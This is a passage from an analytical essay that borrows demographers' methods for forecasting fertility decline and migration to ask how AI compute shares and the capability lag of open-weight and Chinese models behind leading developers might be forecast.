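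| Topic | Forecasts graded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |

Industry forecasts, which cover products, adoption and company behaviour, scored best. This is only weak evidence against the view that holders are harder to forecast than totals, because few of these forecasts were about particular companies. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all ten, and only one depended on a particular company. Most of the others were about whether anyone would do something. In 2022, for example, the editors predicted that a major website such as Reddit would sell its content to an AI company such as OpenAI. The prediction was scored as correct when OpenAI made a deal with Shutterstock, a picture library.

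The only industry forecast that depended on a particular company was wrong. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that Apple's research would speed up the spread of personal AI running on people's own devices. Such AI did spread, but because of small open-weight models and other companies' assistants. In January 2026 Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to run Siri. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* concludes that the prediction had merged two forecasts, "what happens and who makes it happen, and the second is much harder". This supports forecasting AI totals and AI leaders separately.

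Their record as a whole supports that conclusion only weakly. Across all topics, twelve of the 69 forecasts depended on one named company:

| Year made | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough in the game StarCraft | Hit |
| 2019 | Google has a breakthrough in quantum computing that leads to at least five start-ups | Partial |
| 2020 | DeepMind has another major breakthrough in biology | Hit |
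| 2020 | Facebook has a breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality | Miss |
| 2020 | Nvidia fails to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Hit |
| 2021 | DeepMind has a major breakthrough in the physical sciences | Hit |
| 2021 | Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of research on general AI | Miss |
| 2021 | The market value of ASML, a maker of chip equipment, reaches $500 billion | Miss |
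| 2022 | DeepMind trains a much larger version of its model Gato | Miss |
| 2022 | Nvidia forms a partnership with a developer of general AI | Partial |
| 2024 | Nvidia's challengers fail to dent its position | Hit |
| 2024 | Apple's research speeds up the spread of AI on personal devices | Miss |

These twelve score 50 per cent, and the other 57 score 59 per cent. With so few forecasts, a gap of nine points could easily be chance. The editors also graded their own forecasts, and because they chose events that were unlikely to happen, one group may have been harder to forecast than the other.

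Three of the five correct predictions were that DeepMind would have another breakthrough of the kind it was already known for. The other two were that Nvidia would keep its lead and that it would fail to make a purchase. The editors were most accurate when they predicted that a company would carry on much as before, and least accurate when they predicted that one would rise. This fits the evidence that large holders of compute tend to remain large, even if their exact order is hard to predict.

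The Anthropic prediction shows how much a forecast's grade depends on its deadline. The editors made it in 2021, the year that former OpenAI staff founded the company, and graded it a miss in 2022. By the end of 2025 Anthropic was probably among the three largest users of AI compute, so the editors had named the right company several years early. They think they miss more often on timing than on direction. They were also too early on a trend in 2023, when they predicted a training run costing more than $1 billion within a year.

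A forecast about a country can come true in more ways than a forecast about a company. In 2025 the editors predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. They counted this as correct when Kimi K3 took first place in a web development ranking in July 2026. First place for any Chinese laboratory on any of several leaderboards would have counted.

### Two forecasts about the race

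The *AI 2027* scenario predicts the size of the leading AI company's lead without predicting which company it will be. The leader is a fictional company called OpenBrain, with competitors three to nine months behind. In early 2026, the forecasters judged that the leading American developers were within about two months of each other, so the scenario had predicted too large a lead.

Their compute figures allow a more direct test. AI 2027 has the world's compute growing 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share growing 1.5-fold, which together give the leader 3.4-fold growth. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 make it possible to check all three, taking OpenAI as the leader:

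| Growth per year | AI 2027 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute | 2.25-fold | about 3-fold | 25% too low |
| Leader's share of it | 1.5-fold | about 1.33-fold | 13% too high |
| Leader's compute | 3.4-fold | about 4-fold | 15% too low |

The forecast of the share was better than the forecast of the total, the reverse of the pattern in population. The two errors partly offset each other, so the forecast of the leader's compute was more accurate than the forecast of the world's. This is only one year of a forecast that runs to the end of 2027, and the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is so wide that OpenAI's share could have fallen slightly during the year or grown by about two-thirds.

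*Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made bolder claims. It predicted human-level AI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that he expected compute and algorithms each to add half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold each and tenfold growth in effective compute together. Epoch AI's later figures of 3.6 and 3.0 give 10.7-fold growth, very close to his forecast. But much of the period those figures cover was already over when Aschenbrenner wrote, so he was partly describing a trend that others had measured.

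By May 2026, Dubach had counted eight correct predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight failed ones about politics and the economy. He concludes that Aschenbrenner's method works for scaling trends and total investment but is fragile for things like elections. This resembles the split between forecasting total compute and forecasting who will hold it, but the failed predictions were mostly about governments, so they hardly test whether anyone can forecast which company will lead. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, also evaluated Aschenbrenner's essay, but left the analysis to Anthropic's model Claude, so its grades depend on Claude's reading of both the essay and the evidence.

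The essay's clearest prediction about who would hold advanced AI was that open models would fade as American companies learned to protect their secrets. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American ones. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to guard their secrets because he thought this would keep rivals out for much longer than a few months, so the fact that the very best models are still closed is only a partial defense of the prediction.

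### A record that would settle the question

A fair test would have the same people forecast the world's compute and each company's share of it, on the same day and for the same date. The error for each company would then divide neatly into two parts:

company's forecast ÷ outcome = (total's forecast ÷ outcome) × (share's forecast ÷ outcome)

For AI 2027's growth figures in 2025, this is 0.84 = 0.75 × 1.125. A perfect forecast would give 1 for each term. If the share term were further from 1 than the total term in most years and for most companies, compute would follow the same pattern as population.

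The forecasters would also need to be more accurate than simple rules. The obvious rules are that total compute keeps growing at last year's rate and that each holder's share stays the same. Forecasts that don't improve on these rules add nothing, even if their errors look small.

Two kinds of existing question come close to asking who will hold AI compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks about the nationality of whoever carries out a training run of at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. A page from Metaculus (2024) lists a question about how far apart the largest models of authoritarian and other countries will be in 2030. The answers range from 5.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 50. Only 24 people had answered it, compared with 89 for the question about the largest run overall.

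A good forecasting record would take years to build. Following ten companies for five years would provide 50 tests of forecasts of company shares but only five of forecasts of the total, and a single boom or slump could affect all five. Outsiders would also need better data on current holdings. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's holdings at the end of 2025 is so wide that forecasts of 1.1 million and 2.4 million H100-equivalents could both be considered correct.

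Researchers could start by applying the two simple rules to each quarter of Epoch AI's existing ownership estimates. The results would show whether the total has been steadier than the shares, and would set the standard that human forecasters have to beat.

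## Diffusion: how demographers forecast the spread of low fertility, and whether AI capabilities spread alike

We could forecast perfectly who will own the world's chips and still not know who will have capable AI, because capabilities can spread without chips changing owners. Small families spread in a similar way, as people in one country after another began having them over about two centuries. Demographers call this process diffusion, and the UN now uses a statistical model to forecast the rest of it.

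### How small families spread

In 1963 Ansley Coale of Princeton University started the European Fertility Project to test the theory that industry, rising incomes and city life had caused Europe's birth rates to fall. The researchers collected records for hundreds of provinces and dated the start of each province's decline to when births within marriage had dropped by 10 per cent.

Economic conditions explained these dates less well than the theory predicted. France's decline began around 1800, about seventy years before that of England, which was far more industrial. Provinces that shared a language or culture tended to begin at about the same time, even when their incomes differed. In Belgium, French-speaking districts began before nearby Dutch-speaking districts with similar economies. The economic historians John Brown and Timothy Guinnane later objected that provinces were too large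 and varied to reveal the effects of local economic change, so the project may have underestimated the effect of income.

In 1996 John Bongaarts and Susan Watkins found signs of diffusion in 69 developing countries. Over time, countries began their fertility decline at lower and lower levels of development. Once a few countries in a region had begun, their neighbours followed sooner than one would expect from their own level of development.

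Fertility also tended to fall faster in countries where the decline started later. England took about sixty years to go from roughly five children per woman to two, while South Korea went from six to two in little more than twenty. But in much of sub-Saharan Africa, fertility started falling late and has fallen slowly. Bongaarts and Watkins linked the pace of a country's decline to how developed the country already was when the decline started.

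The course of the decline was easier to predict than its start. Hardly any country that began it ever went back to large families.

### The UN's model, step by step

A team led by Leontine Alkema published the UN's current fertility model in 2011. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes three phases: high fertility, decline, and low fertility. The forecasters don't model the high phase, because nearly every country has left it.

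During the decline, the expected fall depends on how high fertility still is. The fall is slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the end. The UN describes this with a double-logistic curve, which subtracts one S-shaped curve from another. *How Do Education and Family Planning Accelerate Fertility Decline?* gives the curve in a form equivalent to this one:

expected fall in five years = d ÷ (1 + e^(−4.4(f − b)/v)) − d ÷ (1 + e^(−4.4(f − a)/u))

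Here f is the current number of children per woman and d is the fastest possible fall. The decline speeds up as fertility drops past a and slows down as it drops past b, and u and v set how gradual these changes are. For an invented country with d = 0.8, a = 5.75, u = 1.5, b = 2 and v = 2, the curve gives:

| Children per woman now | Expected fall over five years |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.26 |
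| 5 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.40 |

A country that followed this curve exactly would take 35 years to go from six children per woman to fewer than two. Real countries deviate from it, so the forecasters add a random error at each step.

Each country has its own five values, but a country that has only just begun its decline has too little data to estimate them. The forecasters therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assume that all countries' values come from one worldwide distribution, and estimate that distribution and each country's values together. Statisticians say that a country with little data "borrows strength" from the others.

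A simplified calculation for one country shows how this works. Suppose the fastest fall averages 0.7 children per five years across the world, but the first two steps measured in a new country average 1.0. The country may really be fast, or it may have had two unusual periods. If the variance of a single step is four times the variance between countries, the weight on the country's own record is

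weight = number of steps ÷ (number of steps + 4)

With two steps the weight is a third, so the estimate is 0.8. If the country still averages 1.0 after eight steps, the weight is two-thirds and the estimate rises to 0.9. The full model estimates all five values this way at once.

Low fertility needs different treatment. Raftery and colleagues counted a country as having finished its decline once fertility had risen for two five-year periods in a row while below two children. From then on, fertility drifts towards a long-run level:

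next fertility = long-run level + r × (current fertility − long-run level) + random error

If r is 0.9 and the long-run level is 2.1, a country at 1.4 children would on average rise to 1.47 in five years. Raftery and colleagues used 2.1 for every country, but later versions give each country its own long-run level. Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2018) explain in *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* that a country that hasn't reached this phase has no data from which to estimate its own level. Its level has to be estimated from other countries.

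### Start dates, stalls and the floor

The model doesn't forecast when a country's fertility will begin to decline. Forecasters apply a fixed rule to past data to find each country's start date, and the curve describes only what happens afterwards. This matters little now that fertility has begun to fall in almost every country, but it would have been a serious gap for a forecaster in 1950.

The curve also doesn't allow for stalls. It always predicts a fall in fertility, so a pause can appear only as random error. Kenya's fertility fell from about eight children per woman in the late 1970s to about five in the late 1990s, then stayed there for several years. *Flexible Modeling of Demographic Transition Processes with a Bayesian Hierarchical B-splines Model* (2023) finds that the double-logistic curve fits Thailand reasonably well but misses the pattern elsewhere, and proposes a more flexible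 curve.

The floor has caused the most trouble. By 2010, 21 countries met Raftery and colleagues' rule for having finished the decline: 19 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore. Fertility has since fallen to about 1.6 children per woman in the United States and below one in Singapore, further from the replacement level of 2.1 in both cases. The rule also skewed the evidence, because countries counted towards the estimate of recovery only after their fertility had begun to recover.

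Forecasts of the decline itself have a better record. According to *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, tests on past data suggested that the UN's new methods gave accurate ranges of uncertainty. Those tests came before the fertility surprises of the 2020s.

### How far behind the followers are

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a country's fertility decline is a developer reaching a level of capability that the leader reached earlier. Researchers can measure how many months behind the leader the developer was.

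Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no available model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The "not significantly better" criterion makes the gap look smaller. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score, the gap grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but their uncertainty ranges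 overlap.

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which are mostly open-weight, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag came early, when no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI treated scores within one point of each other as equal in this comparison, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

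The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school testing, with AI models as the students and test tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then checks when an American model first had the same ability as the model being tested. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind American models. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about two months behind. The eight-month figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public.

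*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, which probably explains part of the difference.

The choice of test matters even when someone other than the developer chooses it. Evaluations of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, used different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered both general and cyber security skills, while Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber security. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

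| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber security (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Longer simulated cyberattacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |

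One model can therefore be three to seven months behind, depending on the task. A forecast of "the lag" means little unless the forecaster specifies the capability and the test.

All these figures may also be too low, because they compare released models. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies sometimes do not release their most capable models.

### Months behind and distance behind

A lag in months tells a forecaster when followers will reach a fixed level. It doesn't tell how much better the leader will be by then. If the lag is steady,

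distance behind = lag × speed of the frontier

Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while models without this ability improved by 6. A follower six months behind would be 3 points below a frontier moving at the slower speed and 7 points below one moving at the faster speed. The gap in capability can therefore widen even if the lag in time stays the same.

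Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between open-weight models and the frontier in early 2026. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points. This is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four months.

An eight-month lag can also mean a large difference in what models can do. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, this means GPT-5.5 has about 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

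By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of test performance also falls, by five- to tenfold a year. Similarly, Bongaarts and Watkins found that countries began their fertility decline at ever lower levels of development.

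A bank that wants to know when ordinary criminals will have today's best hacking tools needs to forecast how long they will take to reach a fixed level of capability. If it wants to know whether defenders with the newest models will stay ahead of those criminals, it needs to forecast the distance between the two groups. The UN's fertility curve helps only with the first kind of forecast, because fertility falls towards a low level and then roughly stops, while the AI frontier keeps moving.

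### Why the lag might stay steady

Followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho considers three ways followers could make up for this.

Followers could invent better methods than the leaders, but Ho doubts it, because testing new methods also takes compute and the richest companies can hire the best researchers. Followers could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy from followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

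Ho finds the case strongest for distillation, in which followers put many questions to a leading model and train their own models on the answers. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that this makes followers' compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

A rough calculation connects the compute gap to the lag. The formula for how far a forecast of the largest training run was behind works for followers too:

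lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Sevilla and Roldán found that the compute in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold and each operation achieves six times as much every year, effective compute grows 27-fold. For followers whose effective compute grows at the same rate, this implies:

| Compute gap | Lag |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 months |
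| 10-fold | 8 months |
| 30-fold | 12 months |

A tenfold gap implies roughly the lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek, and a threefold gap, which distillation might leave, implies the average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models. The match may be partly luck, because if algorithms improve only threefold a year, a figure Epoch AI has also published, the tenfold gap implies a lag of almost eleven months.

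Because the formula uses logarithms, the lag changes much less than the compute gap. If the leaders' advantage tripled from tenfold to thirtyfold, the lag would grow by only about half. Lags could therefore be easier to forecast than shares of compute, though they could still change over time. Ho thinks export controls and the American boom in data centres could widen the compute gap between the United States and China in the near term, and that AI could widen the capability gap by speeding up research mainly at the companies with the most compute.

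### Copying and dividing

Suppose three companies own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the world's compute. If the smallest doubles its share, the others must lose 10 percentage points between them. Now suppose the companies' models score 160, 150 and 140 on a capability index, and someone else releases an open-weight model that scores 155. Two of the companies can now use a better model than their own, and no model's score has fallen.

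Forecasting who will have capable AI differs from forecasting who will hold compute mainly because a model can be copied to thousands of places, while a chip can be in only one. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and running it on its own servers, at no loss to Z.ai.

Forecasting errors therefore behave differently for chips and capabilities. When chips are scarce, one company's unexpected gain is another's loss, so the errors in their forecasts offset each other. An unexpected open release makes the forecasts for every follower too low at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 organisations a 10 per cent chance of having a certain capability by year-end. If each has to develop it separately, the final number will probably be between 5 and 15. If one developer openly releases a suitable model, it could be close to 100.

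Like an AI capability, low fertility spreads without anyone having to give it up, so it is a closer comparison in this respect than migration. But low fertility spread through the decisions of millions of couples, which is partly why the UN can fit a smooth curve to it, while the spread of an AI capability can depend on one company's choice.

Those choices are hard to predict. Ho points out that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later backed away from them and then said it would eventually release some again. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Cottier, who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, concluded that diffusion can be slow when training is expensive and developers keep their weights private. If either condition changes, past lags may predict future ones poorly.

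A copied model still needs chips to run. An organisation with ten times as much compute can run roughly ten times as many copies, so the division of compute affects how much work each holder can get out of the same model.

### What a forecasting model for lags would need

The UN's method could be adapted to AI. For each subject, such as mathematics or cyber security, researchers would choose fixed levels of difficulty and record when the first model reached each one and when every other developer did. They could then estimate

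log(lag) = overall average + difference for the developer + difference for the subject + random error

A forecast for a new developer would draw on the records of other developers, just as a forecast for a new country draws on other countries. Suppose the average lag is six months, and a newcomer's first two models are three months behind. With the same weight of one-third on its own record, the forecast lag for its next model is 4.8 months. Researchers could add the size of the compute gap and the price of access to the leading model, and test whether they improve the forecasts.

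Ševčíková and colleagues compared ways of forecasting fertility for regions within 47 countries. The best method multiplied the national forecast by a regional factor that changed slowly. This suggests a simpler starting point for AI, which is to forecast the frontier first and then give each follower a slowly changing lag.

The lag model would also need to include capability levels that followers haven't reached yet. In April 2024, an analyst who averaged only completed lags would have left out Chinese developers' attempt to match GPT-4, which turned out to have the longest lag in Epoch AI's series. Such omissions make followers look faster than they are, much as the UN's rule for low fertility left out countries that had not recovered.

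The model should also account for errors in past measurements. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, added this to the UN's model because many countries' past fertility rates are themselves estimates. AI scores are estimates too. The best data would come from private tests that one group gives to every important model soon after release, along with estimates of the compute behind each model and, ideally, the leaders' scores before release.

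Even then, forecasters would have little data. The UN has decades of data for about 200 countries, whereas AI forecasters have a few years of data on perhaps a dozen serious followers, many of which learn from the same leading models. Epoch AI's four-month average covers 148 days, but only a handful of releases in that period raised the open-weight record, so the average contains much less information than 148 separate measurements would.

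### Testing whether lags are stable

Researchers could fit the model to lags up to the end of 2024 and use it to predict those of 2025 and 2026. A reasonable standard would be for most predictions to fall within two months of the actual lag, and for the model to predict better than repeating the previous average would. The forecasts should also remain accurate on private tests and after a large change, such as a new kind of model or a major developer's decision to stop publishing weights.

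The evidence so far is mixed. On Epoch AI's index, the average open-weight lag changed by only one month between its two periods. In cyber security, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. But the lag for Chinese models ranged from 4 to 14 months, so a constant forecast of the seven-month average would sometimes have been wrong by a factor of two.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in a popular ranking of chatbots. American officials and AI companies had been reassured by estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have disappeared. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models in preliminary cyber-security tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*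 put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber security, so a lag remained there even if it had disappeared in chat.

The leading followers have changed more often than the lag has. In 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each had a model that led the Chinese or open-weight field on some measure. If the lag stays within a few months through such changes, forecasters could estimate when a capability will become widely available without knowing which company will release it.

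## Flows: how demographers forecast migration, and what moves between AI holders

New users can copy an open-weight model while existing holders keep it, but a rented chip serves one customer at a time. Forecasting who will use the world's chips therefore requires predicting transfers between holders. The equivalent in population forecasting is migration, which demographers predict badly.

### How badly migration forecasts have done

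The National Research Council also checked the net migration rates in its nine sets of country projections. Almost 40 per cent had the wrong sign, meaning that forecasters expected a country to gain people through migration when it lost them, or the reverse. That is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Of the rates with the right sign, two-thirds were at least double the true figure or less than half of it. So only about one in five rates had the right sign and was within a factor of two of the true figure.

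This did little harm for most countries, because half of them gained or lost less than 0.2 per cent of their population a year through migration in the early 1990s. The damage came from a few extreme cases such as Kuwait, which lost 30 per cent of its people through migration between 1990 and 1995, mostly because of the Gulf War. Errors in projected migration were about five times as large in countries that had such upheavals as elsewhere. Overall, migration contributed slightly more than fertility to the error in country populations, and twice as much as mortality. Fertility errors had a larger effect in longer forecasts, but the National Research Council found that migration mattered about as much in short forecasts as in long ones.

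Migration can also surprise forecasters in countries at peace. In projections based on the UK's 2020 population, ONS assumed that England would gain 215,500 people through international migration in the year to mid-2023. It now estimates the gain at 827,200, nearly four times as many. The difference is about 1 per cent of England's population.

ONS then raised its long-run assumption for the UK, and later cut it again:

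| Starting year of the projections | Assumed long-run net migration to the UK, per year |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 190,000 |
| 2020 | 205,000 |
| 2021 | 315,000 |
| 2022 | 340,000 |
| 2024 | 230,000 |

The figure for 2021 comes from the BBC's *Net migration to push UK population to 74m by 2036, ONS projects*. ONS's latest estimates show that net migration peaked at 944,000 in the year to March 2023, then fell to 331,000 in 2024 and 171,000 in 2025. For the year to June 2026, ONS's *Long-term international migration, provisional* gives 77,000. ONS had assumed 138,000 in projections published two months before that year ended.

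Forecasters were also unsure about past migration. ONS used to estimate British people's moves from a passenger survey that missed many of those moves. In November 2025 it switched to tax, benefit and education records and revised its figures back to 2021. Crofts (2026) explains in *Net migration continues to fall* that some people took the higher figures to mean Britons were leaving in record numbers, when their departures had been fairly stable.

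### Holding migration constant

The simplest way to forecast migration is to assume that it will stay as it is. Another is to assume that it will be zero, which sounds absurd for a country such as Australia but is hard to beat on average. The National Research Council compared the two on UN estimates going back to 1950. Here are the results for two periods, as average errors in net migrants per thousand people a year:

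| Method | Error for 1985–90 | Error for 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume zero | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Keep the level of 5 years earlier | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Keep the level of 10 years earlier | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Keep the level of 20 years earlier | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Keep the level of 30 years earlier | 5.1 | 6.4 |

Across all periods, assuming constant migration gave better forecasts than assuming zero migration for up to ten years ahead, but worse ones after that. In the early 1990s, when migration rose sharply, assuming zero was better at every forecast length. Results varied widely between countries. Assuming constant migration was better for the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and Mexico, because these countries gained or lost people steadily for decades.

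A worldwide forecast can't simply hold every country's migration rate constant. If the receiving countries grow faster than the sending ones, they will soon gain more people than the others lose. The National Research Council avoided this by holding the number of migrants constant.

### Counting departures where they start

Andrei Rogers, an American demographer, argued that forecasters should stop using net migration. Rogers and Philipov (1979), in *Multiregional Methods for Subnational Population Projections*, point out that "there is no such individual as a net migrant". People leave one place and arrive in another, so the number of moves depends on how many people live in the place they leave.

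Their example is the Soviet Union in 1970, with 136 million people in urban areas and 106 million in rural areas. For every thousand urban residents, there were 17 births, 8 deaths, 27 arrivals from the countryside and 11 departures to it each year. The urban population was therefore growing by 2.5 per cent a year, of which 1.6 points came from migration, while the rural population was shrinking by 1.1 per cent a year.

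A forecaster who keeps these growth rates fixed makes the cities' gains depend on the cities' own size. The multiregional method instead applies a leaving rate to each starting population. The 27 arrivals per thousand urban residents were the same people as 35 departures per thousand rural residents. With births and deaths included, the calculation for each year is

next urban population = urban × (1 + 0.009 − 0.011) + rural × 0.035

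next rural population = rural × (1 + 0.010 − 0.035) + urban × 0.011

The first number added in each bracket is births minus deaths, and the number subtracted is the leaving rate. The two methods agree almost exactly in the first year, but after ten years they have moved apart:

| Millions of people | 1970 | 1980, fixed net rates | 1980, fixed leaving rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 136 | 174.1 | 168.5 |
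| Rural | 106 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| Total | 242 | 269.0 | 265.7 |

The net rates give a larger total partly because they add more migrants to the cities than they remove from the countryside. By the tenth year, the cities are gaining 2.7 million migrants while the countryside is losing only 2.0 million. After a century, the cities would be gaining 26 million a year, while the countryside, with 35 million people, would be losing fewer than a million. This can't happen with leaving rates, because every migrant added to one place is subtracted from the other. The population instead settles at about three-quarters urban.

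The Soviet census of 1979 counted 163.6 million urban residents and 98.8 million rural ones. Projecting nine years with the leaving rates gives 165.4 million and 97.8 million, while the net rates give 169.8 million and 96.0 million. The leaving rates were closer on both counts, though one census is a small test.

Plane's *Requiem for the Fixed‐Transition‐Probability Migrant* criticizes Rogers's alternative to net rates but agrees that net rates are unsound, because they divide migrants by a population that was never at risk of making the move. But leaving rates ignore conditions at the destination, so a forecast based on them adds no extra migrants when a city doubles its wages. *Modeling Alternative Projections of International Migration* argues that forecasters should treat migration as an interaction between the sending and receiving places, which researchers often do for moves within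 countries but rarely for moves between them.

Leaving rates also change as migrants help their relatives and friends follow. The National Research Council describes a study of migration from Mexico to the United States between 1965 and 1995. A model with fixed leaving rates for each age and sex would have put the Mexican population in the United States 85 per cent too low by the end of that period. A model whose rates rose as more Mexicans gained experience of migrating fit the data much better.

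The ONS uses leaving rates for moves between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, partly because rates can't produce a negative population. It uses a fixed number for migration from abroad.

### Gravity models and a return to normal

Gravity models take their name from Newton's law, in which two bodies attract each other more strongly the larger they are. In the version that Azose and Raftery (2015), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration*, tested, a country's migration depends on its own population, L, and that of the rest of the world, M:

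arrivals = a × L^α × M^β

departures = b × L^γ × M^δ

The exponents α and β are the same for every country, while a and b are fitted to each country's past. If α and β were both 1, doubling both populations would quadruple arrivals. Net migration is the difference between two large flows, so a small error in either flow can make the net figure badly wrong.

Azose and Raftery's own model has no explanation of why people move. It assumes that each country has a normal level of net migration and tends to return to it:

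next rate = normal rate + φ × (current rate − normal rate) + random error

This model has the same form as the UN's model for countries with low fertility. If a country normally gains 2 people per thousand a year, is now gaining 10, and has a φ of 0.5, the expected rate falls to 6 after one five-year step, then to 4, then to 3. As with fertility, the estimates for countries with little data draw partly on data from the other countries.

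The formula doesn't make net migration across the world add up to zero, so the model corrects every simulated future. Suppose a country of 100 million people gains a million migrants and two countries of 50 million each lose 300,000. Gains then exceed losses by 400,000. The model removes this excess in proportion to population, taking 200,000 from the large country and 100,000 from each of the others. The large country now gains 800,000 and each of the others loses 400,000. In practice the correction is small, changing a country's migration rate by less than 0.2 per thousand in over 95 per cent of cases.

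Azose and Raftery hid the most recent 5, 15 or 30 years of data on 197 countries and asked each method to predict them. The errors are again in net migrants per thousand people a year:

| Method | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to normal (Azose and Raftery) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Constant numbers | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Constant rates | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Gravity model | 4.7 | 6.6 | 12.3 |

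Their model did best at every forecast length, though by only about 10 per cent at five years. It probably does well because it lets an unusual surge fade, as the zero assumption would, but allows a country that has long attracted migrants to continue doing so. The comparison didn't include the zero assumption, which did best over long periods in the National Research Council's test, so it doesn't show how much the model improves on that assumption.

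Other tests support choosing a method for each flow. *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration* (2019), by Jakub Bijak and colleagues, compared rival models on UK data and found that none suited every flow. Welch, a doctoral student of Raftery's, returned to modelling separate flows, from each of the 200 most populous countries to each of the others. This produced smaller errors than existing methods, but it needs estimates of almost 40,000 flows, many from countries with poor records.

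### Why wars and new laws defeat the models

All of these methods rely on past flows, and the largest errors come from events that have little connection to those flows. A forecaster could not have predicted Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait from Kuwait's earlier migration. The National Research Council adds that governments can change migration much faster than they can change births or deaths. Migration also lacks a long trend like the decline in fertility, which gave forecasters something to follow.

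ONS lists five rule changes from 2024 and 2025 that it says may explain part of the fall in UK migration. Among other things, they stopped most foreign students from bringing family members and closed a visa route for care workers. A statistician with perfect data up to 2023 could not have calculated which rules a later government would choose.

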